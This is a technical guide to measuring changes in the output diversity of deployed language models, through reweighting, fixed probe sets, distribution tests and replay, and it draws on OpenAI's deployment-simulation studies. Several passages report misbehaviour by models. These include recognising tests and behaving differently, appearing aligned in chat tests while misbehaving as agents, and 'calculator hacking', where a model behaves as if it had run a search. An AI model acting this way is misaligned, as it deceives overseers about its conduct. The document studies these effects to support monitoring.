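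Reweighting by broad topic is likely to reduce the effective sample size only modestly. Chatterji and colleagues reported topic shares for ChatGPT. If a team used those shares, with the remaining messages as a sixth group, to reweight July 2025 traffic to the July 2024 mix, the weights would range from about 0.3 to 2.4. The effective sample size for 10,000 responses would be about 8,000. Weighting on many features at once causes a larger reduction. In a worked example with simulated survey data, *balance* adjusts 1,000 respondents for gender, age and income. The largest weight is 11.65 times the average, and the effective sample size is 527.

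The formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to what the team measures, and *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) warns that ignoring the quantity of interest can introduce a substantial error. Suppose surprise has a standard deviation of 1.5 bits among creative responses and 0.5 bits in the other two contexts. The reweighted sample then estimates average conditional entropy as precisely as about 12,600 responses drawn at the reference mix, rather than the 7,273 the formula gives, because it contains many responses from the noisiest context. If code were the noisy context, the formula would overstate the precision instead.

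Weighting also increases the small-sample bias of the entropy estimate. With 32 types, the usual estimate is about 0.002 bits too low for 10,000 equally weighted responses and roughly 0.045 bits too low for an effective sample of 500. Because the classifier's weights are estimates, each round of the bootstrap should retrain the classifier. *balance* notes that its simple variance formula treats the weights as fixed, and recommends a bootstrap to anyone who needs to account for the uncertainty in the weights.

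A monitoring team can often avoid these drawbacks by choosing which conversations to score. Pollsters can use only the people who reply, but a busy assistant's log holds far more conversations than anyone will score. If the team first sorts a large batch by context, it can draw 5,000 code, 2,500 factual and 2,500 creative conversations, which matches the old mix without weights. Reweighting is useful when some context has too few conversations to draw from, or when the team wants to adjust for more features than it can sort by.

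### Contexts that shrink, vanish or appear

Suppose creative requests fall to 1% of live traffic, with 66% code and 33% factual questions, but make up 25% of the reference mix. In a sample of 10,000, each of the 100 creative responses gets a weight of 25, and the effective sample size drops to about 1,470. The problem is worse for weighted pairwise distance, because a pair of creative responses counts 625 times as much as a pair with weights of 1.

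The standard remedy is trimming, which caps the largest weights. With a cap of 5, creative responses would make up about 6% of the weighted sample instead of 25%. The estimate is steadier, but it no longer describes the reference mix, and if the cap reduces the weights more in some weeks than in others, the weighted mix will again vary from week to week. Pooling several weeks of creative responses seems better if the policy has not changed during those weeks.

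If creative requests vanish completely, reweighting cannot restore them to the sample. *balance* gives the parallel case of a survey meant to describe North America with respondents only from the United States, where no adjustment will make the sample represent Canada. This is dangerous because the effective sample size does not reveal the gap. With code and factual questions at two thirds and one third of traffic, the remaining reference weights of 50% and 25% are already in the right proportion. Every response therefore gets the same weight, and the effective sample size jumps back from 1,470 to 10,000 although a quarter of the reference mix is missing. The team therefore has to report what share of the reference mix the live sample covers. It could fill the gap by generating new responses to old creative prompts, but the logs alone cannot show what the new policy would have produced.

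A use that did not exist in the reference period has a reference weight of zero, so the standardised figure would not change even if the model gave the same response every time in that use.

One way to handle partial overlap is to compare policies only on the kinds of prompt that both periods have in reasonable numbers. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do this for drops in a model's accuracy. They define a shared distribution in which a prompt's weight is proportional to

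p_old(x) p_new(x) / [p_old(x) + p_new(x)].

To sample from the shared mix, they weight each old example by a classifier's probability that it came from the new period, and each new example by the probability that it came from the old one. These weights lie between 0 and 1, so no single example can get an enormous weight, as it could with (1 − p) / p. In the three-context example, the shared mix is about 36% code, 27% factual and 36% creative. Moving from the old mix to the shared one adds 0.55 bits, switching the policy on the shared mix removes 0.73, and moving to the new mix adds 0.18, for a total of zero. Because the shared mix depends on both periods, it suits a single before-and-after comparison better than a weekly chart.

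With whole prompts instead of contexts, a lack of overlap can be harder to see. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) finds that classifier-based ratios usually work when two distributions are close but are often severely inaccurate when they are far apart, and that exponentially more data improves them only linearly. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) explains the problem with two bell curves that barely overlap. Finite samples from the two curves may not overlap at all. The classifier then separates them perfectly, and its estimated ratios approach zero or infinity even though the true ratios are finite.

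A classifier that reads full prompts could easily tell one month from another by the names of new products or people in the news, which probably have little to do with how varied the responses are. The weights would then be extreme for no benefit. *balance* advises researchers to leave out features that are unrelated to the outcome. For prompts, that suggests using only a few features, such as topic, language, length and whether the user specifies a format. Even then, some comparisons may not be possible. Seegmiller and Preum found so little similarity between prompts from different regions that reweighting one region's traffic to resemble another's looks nearly impossible.

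A simple check is to plot the logarithms of the estimated ratios for both sets of prompts, as *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) recommends. If the two sets share few inputs, the values become extremely positive or extremely negative.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses two monitors to detect when reweighting is not enough. The main monitor checks whether new cases look unusual compared with past ones, after a continually updated classifier has reweighted the past cases to match current inputs. The second checks only the inputs. If only the second raises an alarm, the inputs have shifted mildly and the reweighting has corrected for it. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, this suggests that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. If both do, the diagnosis is an input shift too extreme for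 reweighting. In a test on small photographs, the monitor raised no alarm when over half of the images were unaltered and the rest slightly brightened, but it did when 70% were heavily brightened.

The system monitors predictions rather than the variety of generated text, but a team could apply the same logic to a score such as the surprise of each output type. The last diagnosis is the least reliable because if a policy narrows in the same week as a large shift in requests, both monitors will react, and a developer who attributes this to the inputs alone will miss the narrowing.

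### Features left out of the weights

Reweighting removes only the differences that the weights take into account. Keiding and Clayton describe an example from the Danish statistician Westergaard, who in 1882 compared doctors' deaths between 1815 and 1870 with the number predicted by death rates for the general male population. Using the doctors' ages and national rates, he expected 301 deaths and found 341, so doctors seemed less healthy than other men. But they lived mostly in Copenhagen and the provincial towns, where death rates were higher. With separate rates for the capital, the towns and the countryside, the expected number was 392, so doctors seemed healthier than other men in the same kinds of places.

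Cai and colleagues deliberately left education out of a model they trained on people in West Virginia to predict who had a job. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more schooling. Their method attributed much of the drop to a change in the relationship between people's characteristics and employment. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

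If a team leaves a feature out of the weighting, changes in that feature usually get counted in the policy effect. For example, a team that weights only by topic will attribute shifts in what users ask within each topic to the model. Westergaard advised dividing the data until further division no longer changes the result. A team can do this by adding one feature at a time and checking whether the policy effect changes. But each added feature reduces the overlap and the effective sample size, so the team may run out of data before the policy effect stabilizes.

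A team can test the weights by comparing weekday and weekend traffic, which the same model usually serves although the requests differ. When weekend conversations are reweighted to the weekday mix, the policy effect should be zero within sampling error. Any larger effect comes from features that the weights have missed, and a later policy effect of similar size would then be weak evidence that the model has changed.

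### Choosing the reference mix

The policy effect depends on the mix, so the reference weights affect how serious a given narrowing looks. The table applies four sets of weights to the same change, the cut in creative outputs from 32 types to 8. The risk-based weights are an invented example for a company that worries most about uniform creative work.

| Reference mix | Code / factual / creative | Diversity before | Diversity after | Policy effect |
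|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch (the old mix) | 50 / 25 / 25% | 3.75 bits | 3.25 bits | −0.50 bits |
| Pooled over both periods | 37.5 / 25 / 37.5% | 4.31 bits | 3.56 bits | −0.75 bits |
| Equal | 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3% | 4.25 bits | 3.59 bits | −0.67 bits |
| Risk-based | 10 / 20 / 70% | 5.16 bits | 3.76 bits | −1.40 bits |

Using the mix of requests at launch as the reference is easy to explain and keeps every later week comparable with the first, but the mix becomes outdated. A team that still used ChatGPT's July 2024 mix a year later would have given multimedia requests less than a third of their actual share. As old uses die out, the few remaining requests of those kinds get larger weights, and live traffic covers less of the reference mix.

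A full year of pooled traffic covers every season and most current uses, so it is a sensible default reference mix for the main chart. The team has to freeze this mix. If it recalculates the mix every week, the mix will drift with demand, and changes in what users ask will again affect the diversity figure.

Equal weights stop one large context from dominating, so they help reveal narrowing in small languages or unusual tasks. But the weights depend on how the team divides traffic into contexts. Splitting creative requests into poems and stories, for example, would raise their combined weight from a third to a half. Rare contexts also get large weights, which makes the estimate less precise.

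Risk-based weights count a context more heavily if the company judges that a loss of variety there would do more harm. Uniform answers to contested political questions may matter more than uniform code, even if few users ask about politics. A team should present these weights as a judgement and defend them. Keiding and Clayton describe a similar choice in medical statistics, where Mantel and Haenszel distinguished weighting by importance from weighting by precision. Precision weights favour the contexts with the most data and give the least noisy figure, but for live traffic they would change with demand from week to week, and standardisation is meant to prevent that.

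The team has to choose the reference mix before it sees the results, because when a policy broadens in one context and narrows in another, as in the earlier case of code and creative outputs, measured diversity can rise under one mix and fall under another. When the team replaces an outdated mix, it can recalculate the earlier weeks with the new weights and show both series for a while, so that nobody mistakes the switch for a change in the model.

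## Running a fixed probe set

Reweighting adjusts only for the prompt features a team has thought to measure, whereas a probe set holds the prompts themselves constant. The team sends a fixed list of prompts through the deployed system on a schedule, several times each, and measures how much the responses to each prompt vary. Users don't influence the list, so a demand shift cannot change the result. The repeated responses also let the team measure H(Y|X) directly.

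### Building and running the set

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw prompts at random from the reference traffic, context by context, and remove personal details. Equal numbers per context make small contexts easier to measure, and the reference weights can restore the right proportions in the average.
2. Add open-ended prompts that have many acceptable answers, such as a request for a short story or for a bakery's name. Factual questions leave little variety to lose.
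3. Fix everything about the measurement: the text of each prompt, any earlier conversation or attached file, the number of responses, the length limit, and the classifier or embedding model.
4. Sample every prompt repeatedly on a schedule, with each response in a fresh conversation.
5. Subtract each prompt's baseline diversity from its new diversity, then average the differences.

The system prompt, sampling settings, router and retrieval need separate treatment because they are part of the policy. If the probes kept an old system prompt after the live product changed its own, the team would miss any narrowing caused by the new prompt. The main run should therefore take the same route as users' requests, and the team should record its full configuration. A second run can use the current weights with every other setting frozen at its baseline value. If diversity falls in the main run but not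 in the second, the weights are probably not responsible.

The team also needs to know how much its results vary when the model hasn't changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used fixed questions to detect changes in two small open models, such as a greater willingness to comply with harmful requests. Every version of a model answered every question twice. On questions about self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the 5% expected by chance. Results for one unchanged model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers. The team can likewise run its probe set twice in the first week, ideally on different servers, and check that the average difference in diversity is close to zero.

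### How many prompts and how many responses

With 500 prompts and 16 responses to each, a run takes 8,000 generations. If the changes in entropy for single prompts have a standard deviation of 0.8 bits, the mean change has a standard error of

0.8 / √500 ≈ 0.036 bits.

The measured mean change then has to exceed about 0.07 bits to pass the usual 5% test. For an 80% chance of passing, the true change has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.10 bits. Changes in a single context are harder to detect. With 50 prompts in a context, the standard error is about 0.11 bits, so the true change has to be about 0.32 bits for the same 80% chance.

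Much of this precision comes from comparing each prompt with itself from week to week. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons whenever two models answer the same questions, because subtraction removes the differences between questions that affect both models. Suppose entropy varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1.5 bits, since stories allow more variety than factual questions. If the team drew a new random set of 500 prompts each week, the change between two weeks would have a standard error of about 0.095 bits. The team would need about 3,500 prompts a week to match the precision of the fixed set.

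The choice between more prompts and more responses depends on two sources of variance. Some prompts really change more than others, and a limited number of responses adds sampling noise. For a plain average, *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) gives the variance as

(σ_B² + σ_W²/n) / Q,

where Q is the number of prompts, n the number of responses to each, σ_B² the variance of the true values between prompts, and σ_W² the variance of a single response. More responses shrink only the second term, while more prompts shrink both. With a fixed number of generations, the most precise design is therefore one response each to as many prompts as possible. More responses make sense if each prompt has its own cost, such as processing a long document, or if the team has run out of suitable prompts.

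That advice fails for entropy, because small-sample bias hides much of any narrowing when each prompt has only a few responses. The table compares three ways to allocate 8,000 generations to detect a true loss of 1 bit. It assumes that, of the 0.64 variance in the earlier example, 0.25 comes from real differences between prompts and the other 0.39 is noise that halves when the number of responses per prompt doubles.

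| Prompts × responses | Standard error | Measured fall, 32 types to 16 | Measured fall, 4 types to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 8 | 0.032 bits | 0.20 bits | 0.78 bits |
| 500 × 16 | 0.036 bits | 0.36 bits | 0.90 bits |
| 250 × 32 | 0.042 bits | 0.58 bits | 0.95 bits |

The three designs work about equally well for prompts with few types of answer, but 32 responses per prompt is clearly better for open-ended prompts, where the measured fall is about 14 standard errors instead of 6. Sixteen seems a fair default, with more for stories and other open-ended requests. Average pairwise distance avoids the bias, so a team that uses it can generate as few as two responses per prompt and cover more prompts.

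Adding prompts helps only if they differ. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) examined maths problems made by changing the details of a template. A model's score had a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.1 with ten problems from each of ten templates. Kaplan wrote questions in six paraphrases and found that the correlation between paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. A team that includes paraphrases should treat each group of them as one prompt when calculating the interval.

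Adding prompts would probably improve precision more than using a better classifier. In Kaplan's comparisons, the classifier accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability, and most of the rest came from the models' randomness.

### Tests that compare output distributions

Several research groups have built tests that use prompts to detect whether a model has changed. These tests usually check whether an outside provider still serves the same model, or whether an update has changed a particular behaviour.

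Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025, describe a test that a team can check after every batch of prompts without raising the overall risk of a false alarm. They call the task behavioral shift auditing. The old and new versions each answer a prompt once, and a scoring function gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, such as its toxicity. A small neural network, φ, which learns from earlier batches, turns each score into a value between −½ and ½. A running total starts at 1, and after each prompt the test multiplies it by

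1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score).

If the two versions behave alike, this factor averages 1, and the running product of the factors has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the alarm is set at 20. If φ is 0.3 for the old answer and −0.1 for the new one, the factor is 1.4, and nine such results in a row take the product past 20. Dividing each factor by a number slightly above 1 makes the test ignore small changes.

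Richter and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove the safety training from three models, saved ten altered versions of each, and tested them for changes in toxicity. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. When they compared an unchanged model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. The rate was less certain when they set the test to tolerate small changes. At two settings, 3 of 24 runs raised a false alarm for one model, which could be chance.

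*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which needs no scoring function. Every few hours, it sends 800 short requests spread over a fixed set of prompts. It turns the responses into embeddings and measures their distance from the baseline for each prompt. To test whether the total distance could be due to chance, it repeatedly shuffles the old and new responses to each prompt and recalculates the distance. It then accumulates the evidence over successive runs. After an alarm, the latest responses become the new baseline.

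In a validation with hourly runs, the monitor detected switches to a different model family, a new model version, different serving software and lower numerical precision on the first run after each change. It took 18 runs to detect a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Leshin and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate, although the monitor raised only one alarm per change. In December 2025, the monitor flagged a change at a commercial provider, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

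Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare responses by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. Their test checks whether responses from the old and new versions match each other less often than responses from the same version do. With 25 prompts, an average of ten responses to each and a 5% false-alarm rate, its median power (the chance of detecting a real change) was 77.4% against lower-precision and watermarked versions of a model. In summer 2024, the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models as different from Meta's released weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on unofficial services, cautions that a pass applies only to the prompts tested.

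If a provider reveals token probabilities, a team can run an even cheaper test. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send the single letter "x" and compare the average log-probabilities of the first token of the response. They tested 290 slightly altered versions of five models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.915 and Model Equality Testing scored 0.670. They estimate that hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. A team could use a test like this to decide when to run its full probe set ahead of schedule, but not to find out what has changed.

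### Telling less variety from other changes

An alarm from any of these tests means that the outputs have changed, which could mean less variety, more variety, or different responses with the same variety. For each prompt, the distance that Stability Monitor uses has the form

2 D(old, new) − D(old, old) − D(new, new),

where D is the average distance between two responses from the versions named. Suppose a model used to answer a prompt with A half the time and B half the time, and that D counts 1 for different answers and 0 for identical ones. The table shows three possible changes.

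| New answers | D(old, new) | D(new, new) | Test distance | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half C, half D | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | None |
| All A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 bit |
| Three quarters A, one quarter B | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | −0.19 bits |

The test distance is largest for the change that doesn't affect diversity. A mild narrowing produces a small distance, which may be why the temperature cut took so long to detect, since a lower temperature mainly makes responses more uniform.

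However, the formula already contains a measure of diversity. D(new, new) is the average pairwise distance among new responses, and D(old, old) is the same figure for the baseline. A team can subtract D(old, old) from D(new, new) for each prompt and average the differences, with a confidence interval that treats each prompt as one unit. An average clearly below zero is evidence of narrowing. Stability Monitor's responses are only a few tokens long, though, so a team that cares about plots or arguments needs longer ones.

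Behavioral shift auditing needs a different adjustment, because a test that scores single answers for toxicity would not detect a model giving everyone the same harmless joke. The team could draw two responses per prompt from each version and use the distance between the two responses from the same version as the score. A change in that score would indicate a change in variety, and comparing the average scores would show whether variety rose or fell.

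Gao and colleagues found a likely case of reduced variety in their audit. One service, Perplexity, failed the test on every model and set of prompts. In the examples they print, the original model continues a book reference with several publishers and years, while Perplexity's continuations all give St. Martin's Press, 1988. They infer from these samples that Perplexity served a lower-entropy version, but the test itself showed only that Perplexity's outputs differed from the original model's.

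### How probe sets fail

Given the changes in prompts that Seegmiller and Preum found, a probe set from two years ago may no longer resemble current requests. Replacing all the prompts at once would prevent comparison with earlier results, so it is better to replace part of the set each quarter and keep the rest.

Rotating prompts can hide a slow decline if each new prompt gets its baseline when it joins. Suppose the policy loses 0.1 bits of diversity every quarter, and the team replaces 100 of its 500 prompts at the end of each quarter. After a year, the 100 remaining original prompts show a loss of 0.4 bits, while the four newer groups show 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The average is 0.2 bits, half the true loss. The team should instead calculate each quarter's change from the 400 prompts present at both its start and its end, then add up the quarterly changes. Errors can build up in that sum,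 so it also helps to keep a core of prompts that are never replaced. With 250 core prompts, a direct comparison with the first week has a standard error of about 0.05 bits.

A fixed list of probes also misses new uses. If users start to plan holidays with a new image tool, the probes won't measure the variety of those plans. The team can report the share of live traffic in contexts that have probes, and write new probes when the "unassigned" context grows.

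Probes can leak into training, most easily when the team takes them from logs that it also uses as training data. The model may then learn particular responses to those prompts, so that diversity falls on the probes but not elsewhere. If developers adjust the model until its probe score recovers, the opposite can happen, with diversity recovering on the probes but staying low elsewhere. Kaplan describes a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which further safety training on chat-style prompts made a misaligned model look well behaved in chat tests, while it continued to misbehave when acting as an agent. A team should exclude the probes from training and hide some of them from the developers. It can also regularly run fresh prompts from the same reference traffic. If responses to the old probes and the fresh prompts were similarly diverse at the start, a later gap suggests a leak.

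The settings used to run the probes matter as much as the prompts. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice. When three quarters of the training answers were subtly harmful, the model with reasoning on gave acceptable answers to the self-interest questions about 1 percentage point less often than a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points. These figures measure whether answers were acceptable, not how varied they were, but a diversity probe could also miss a change that appears only under some settings. If many users turn reasoning off or have long conversations, some of the probes should match those conditions.

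A model may also detect that probes are tests and answer them differently from users' requests. Taking the prompts from real traffic reduces this risk, but repeated requests from one test account could still look unusual.

### Probes that ask for a particular view

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes default collapse from steerability loss. Default collapse means that responses to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective. Steerability loss means that the model becomes worse at taking another perspective when explicitly asked. For example, if an assistant always advises people to plan their holidays in detail, a neutral probe would show no variety in its advice, but the assistant might still give a good answer to a user who asks for the case for leaving plans open.

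Their theory explains how a small preference can become a large one. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose every response that expresses one view earns Δ more reward than every response that expresses the other. At the optimum, training has multiplied the odds of the first view by exp(βΔ), where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If βΔ is 3, even odds become about 20 to 1, and the entropy of the model's stance falls from 1 bit to about 0.28 bits. Contested questions are useful probes because a small difference in reward can noticeably change the answers.

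Dierking and colleagues used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable options on opposite sides of a cultural value. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one side, then tested them on new questions. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all neutral questions. With more training, they also got worse at choosing the other side on request. The same happened in free-form answers, although the ability to switch sides on request declined later. Some versions that no longer chose the other option could still argue for it in their own words.

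Refusals accounted for only a small share of the failures. In most cases, the models had also lost the ability to recognise which answer expressed the requested view. When Dierking and colleagues briefly trained the final Llama-3.1 versions on recognition questions alone, recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, and the models largely kept their defaults. Some of the improvement may have come from the similar wording of the recognition questions and the steering requests.

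A monitoring team can adapt this design by writing each probe on a contested topic in three forms, one neutral, one asking for a particular view, and one asking for the opposite view. If only the neutral responses narrow, the model has a stronger default but can still express other views. If the responses to the two requests also become more alike, users are losing access to other views even when they ask for them.

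Loss of steerability is a form of cross-context convergence in which the contexts are the requested views. If the team sends both requests equally often and labels each response by the view it supports, I(C;Y) is 1 bit when the model always follows the request and 0 when it always gives the same view. The stance entropy for each request is zero in both cases, so it would not reveal the loss.

Dierking and colleagues trained models to favour one side of a single value, and they caution that this set-up does not represent deployed models, whose training combines many aims. Their results justify including such probes but do not show how common the problem is in live products.

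They also question whether a model needs to change its stance when someone repeats a request. They argue that a deployed model should instead express perspectives in the intended proportions across all the prompts that raise an issue. A model that always takes one side on half of those prompts and the other side on the rest has a stance entropy of zero for each prompt but 1 bit across all of them. For contested topics, the team should therefore also pool the stance labels from its neutral probes, keeping the list of prompts fixed.

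## Replaying the same prompts through the old and new model

A fixed probe set gradually stops resembling what users ask. Replay avoids this by drawing new prompts from live traffic each time and sending them to both the current model and a saved copy of an earlier one. Because both models answer the same prompts, a change in what users ask cannot cause a difference between their outputs.

### How a replay works

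The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations and pick one user message from each. Keep the prefix, which is the conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. Generate several responses to each prefix from the old policy, and the same number from the new one.
3. Measure the diversity of each set of responses with the same classifier or embedding model.
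4. Subtract the old policy's diversity from the new policy's for each prefix, then average the differences.

The two runs need the same length limit, tools, servers and all other settings outside the policy. Each version keeps its own system prompt and temperature, which are part of the policy.

Suppose the average entropy of responses to a single prompt was 3.0 bits in March and 2.4 bits in June, after a change of model. The team runs June's prompts through the March model and gets 2.9 bits. The change of model therefore lowered diversity by 0.5 bits on June's prompts, and the change in prompts accounts for the other 0.1. Replay measures the old model's diversity on the new prompts directly, with every feature of the prompts held constant, whereas reweighting can only estimate it from the features a team has measured.

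Replay requires running the old policy every time, while a probe set requires it only once, to record a baseline. Each replay also uses different prompts, so the gap between the same two policies can widen just because users send more of the requests on which the policies differ. A probe set is therefore better for tracking a trend, while replay is better for measuring how a change of policy affects current users.

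It is safer to regenerate responses from both policies, even though the log already contains one response from the current policy to each prompt and reusing it would save some computation. A replay never exactly reproduces the live product, so comparing logged responses with regenerated ones would count any flaw in the replay as a difference between the policies.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

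The largest published test of replay comes from OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used replay to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. The researchers took prefixes from conversations with the previous model, had the new model write the next response, and used graders to count the misbehaviour. Once the model was released, they applied the same graders to production traffic to check the forecasts.

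The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, using the reasoning version of each model. Each simulation regenerated only one turn per conversation, and a language model graded that turn for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of a tool.

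The comparison method was OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These tests covered only disallowed content. In the 13 disallowed-content cases where the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the Challenging Prompts tests in 7. The simulation's one miss was disallowed sexual content between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 responses in production but fell from 56.2 to 37.8 in the simulation.

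The forecast rates were also fairly close to the production rates. OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. Across 60 pairs of category and deployment, the logarithms of the forecast and production rates had a correlation of 0.91.

For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2, though it was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. Williams and colleagues attribute this to a fixed bias in the simulation, which matters most when rates barely change, as many did between these two models. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was closer in eight of those.

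Williams and colleagues registered the first set of these forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. They replaced it on April 20, after improving the simulation but before anyone on the team had looked at the production results. They corrected two mistakes after seeing the results. One correction strengthened the Challenging Prompts forecasts, so the team no longer treats the simulation's advantage over those tests (p = 0.047) as a confirmed prediction.

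### Prefix error and environment error

A forecast can fail because users talk to the new model differently, or because the replay does not work like the live product. To tell these causes apart, Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's rate for each category in production with its rates when answering prefixes from its own deployment and from GPT-5.2's deployment.

| Error | Rates compared | What differs |
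|---|---|---|
| Environment | Production and own prefixes | The sampling software and the tools |
| Prefix | Own prefixes and GPT-5.2's prefixes | The conversations that the model continues |
| Full forecast | Production and GPT-5.2's prefixes | Both |

Written as ratios, the two errors multiply:

production / forecast = (production / own prefixes) × (own prefixes / forecast).

The first factor is the environment error and the second is the prefix error. The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the production rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 here.

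Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a software difference in how the simulation and the live product sampled from the model. They have since fixed it. Errors in the two factors can also partly cancel, so an accurate forecast does not prove that the environment is realistic.

A diversity team can run the same check by having the current policy regenerate one response to each of its own logged prefixes. The pooled diversity of those responses should match that of the logged ones within sampling error. Environment error also matters less when comparing two policies than when forecasting, because any bias that affects both equally cancels out. Calculator hacking shows that bias doesn't always cancel. For example, if a broken search tool makes responses more uniform, it will do so mainly for the policy that searches more often.

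### Variation within one deployment

Williams and colleagues also followed production rates from week to week. In the median category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between adjacent deployments. Above the 75th percentile, it varied more between deployments, so the largest changes tended to come with a new model. They conclude that prefixes from the most recent weeks would probably have given better forecasts than the longer windows they used.

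Users don't account for all the variation within a deployment. The policy also changed, because OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments while each model was in service. Chance must also play a part for rare behaviours. GPT-5's sample of about 200,000 conversations covers 14 weeks, and if the weekly rates come from that sample, a behaviour with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear less than once a week on average.

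Still, the finding is a reason not to judge a new model by comparing live diversity in the month before its release with the month after. If diversity varies as these rates do, a typical difference between the two months could be no larger than the ordinary variation under one model. In a replay, both models answer the same prefixes, so this variation doesn't affect the comparison.

### Whether models recognise a replay as a test

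A weakness of probe sets is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real use or an evaluation. It classed 5.12% of simulated conversations and 5.38% of real ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional tests. It seemed to recognise the traditional tests by exam-style questions and other obvious features of format. In most of the real conversations it misclassified, users were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

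The second measure was how often the model's reasoning covered how it might be graded or overseen. This happened in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of simulated ones, and between 0.84% and 76% of those from traditional tests. A comment on the forum post of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that simulated conversations scored slightly lower than real ones on such measures because live traffic may contain more tool errors and other surprises, which can lead a model to treat a conversation as a possible test.

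A later replay, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), had less reassuring results. It used 54,218 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote a new final turn for every task, using their own system prompts. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. That traffic came from several models, so it is only a rough baseline.

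If suspecting a test makes a model more cautious and uniform, a new model that suspects one more often than the old model will look narrower in the replay than it is in use. OpenAI checked its comparison of Astra and Sol by leaving out every task on which either model mentioned being evaluated. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol on the full set (34 against 73) and about 57% fewer on the remaining tasks. A diversity team can run the same check, but it will miss any suspicion that the model does not write down.

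### Simulating tools

Replaying a chat about poetry requires only the text. Replaying a coding agent's session is harder, because the agent may have run hundreds of commands on files that have since changed, and the new model must get plausible results for the commands it runs. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, giving the simulator the original session, the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. They then showed a judge model a real ending and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when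 it had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell the endings apart. In the later Astra replay, this rate was 42.6%.

Even realistic simulated tool results can distort measures of diversity. When a model repeats a command from the original session, the simulator returns the original result, so several runs by one model may see the same file listing or error message where live runs would have seen different ones. This could make both policies look more uniform. The original session is also less helpful to the simulator once a model departs from it, so the simulation may be less accurate for the policy that differs more from the logged one. It therefore makes sense to report diversity for tasks with many tool calls separately from diversity for ordinary chat.

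### From misbehaviour rates to diversity

Williams and colleagues measured rates of misbehaviour, not output diversity. OpenAI says the technique could simulate "any deployment-time model property", but nobody has validated it for diversity at this scale, and measuring diversity requires a different design.

A misbehaviour rate is an average over responses, so one response per prefix is enough for an unbiased estimate. One response per prefix can also show how varied the outputs are within a context, H(Y|C), but measuring how varied they are for a single prompt, H(Y|X), requires several responses to that prompt.

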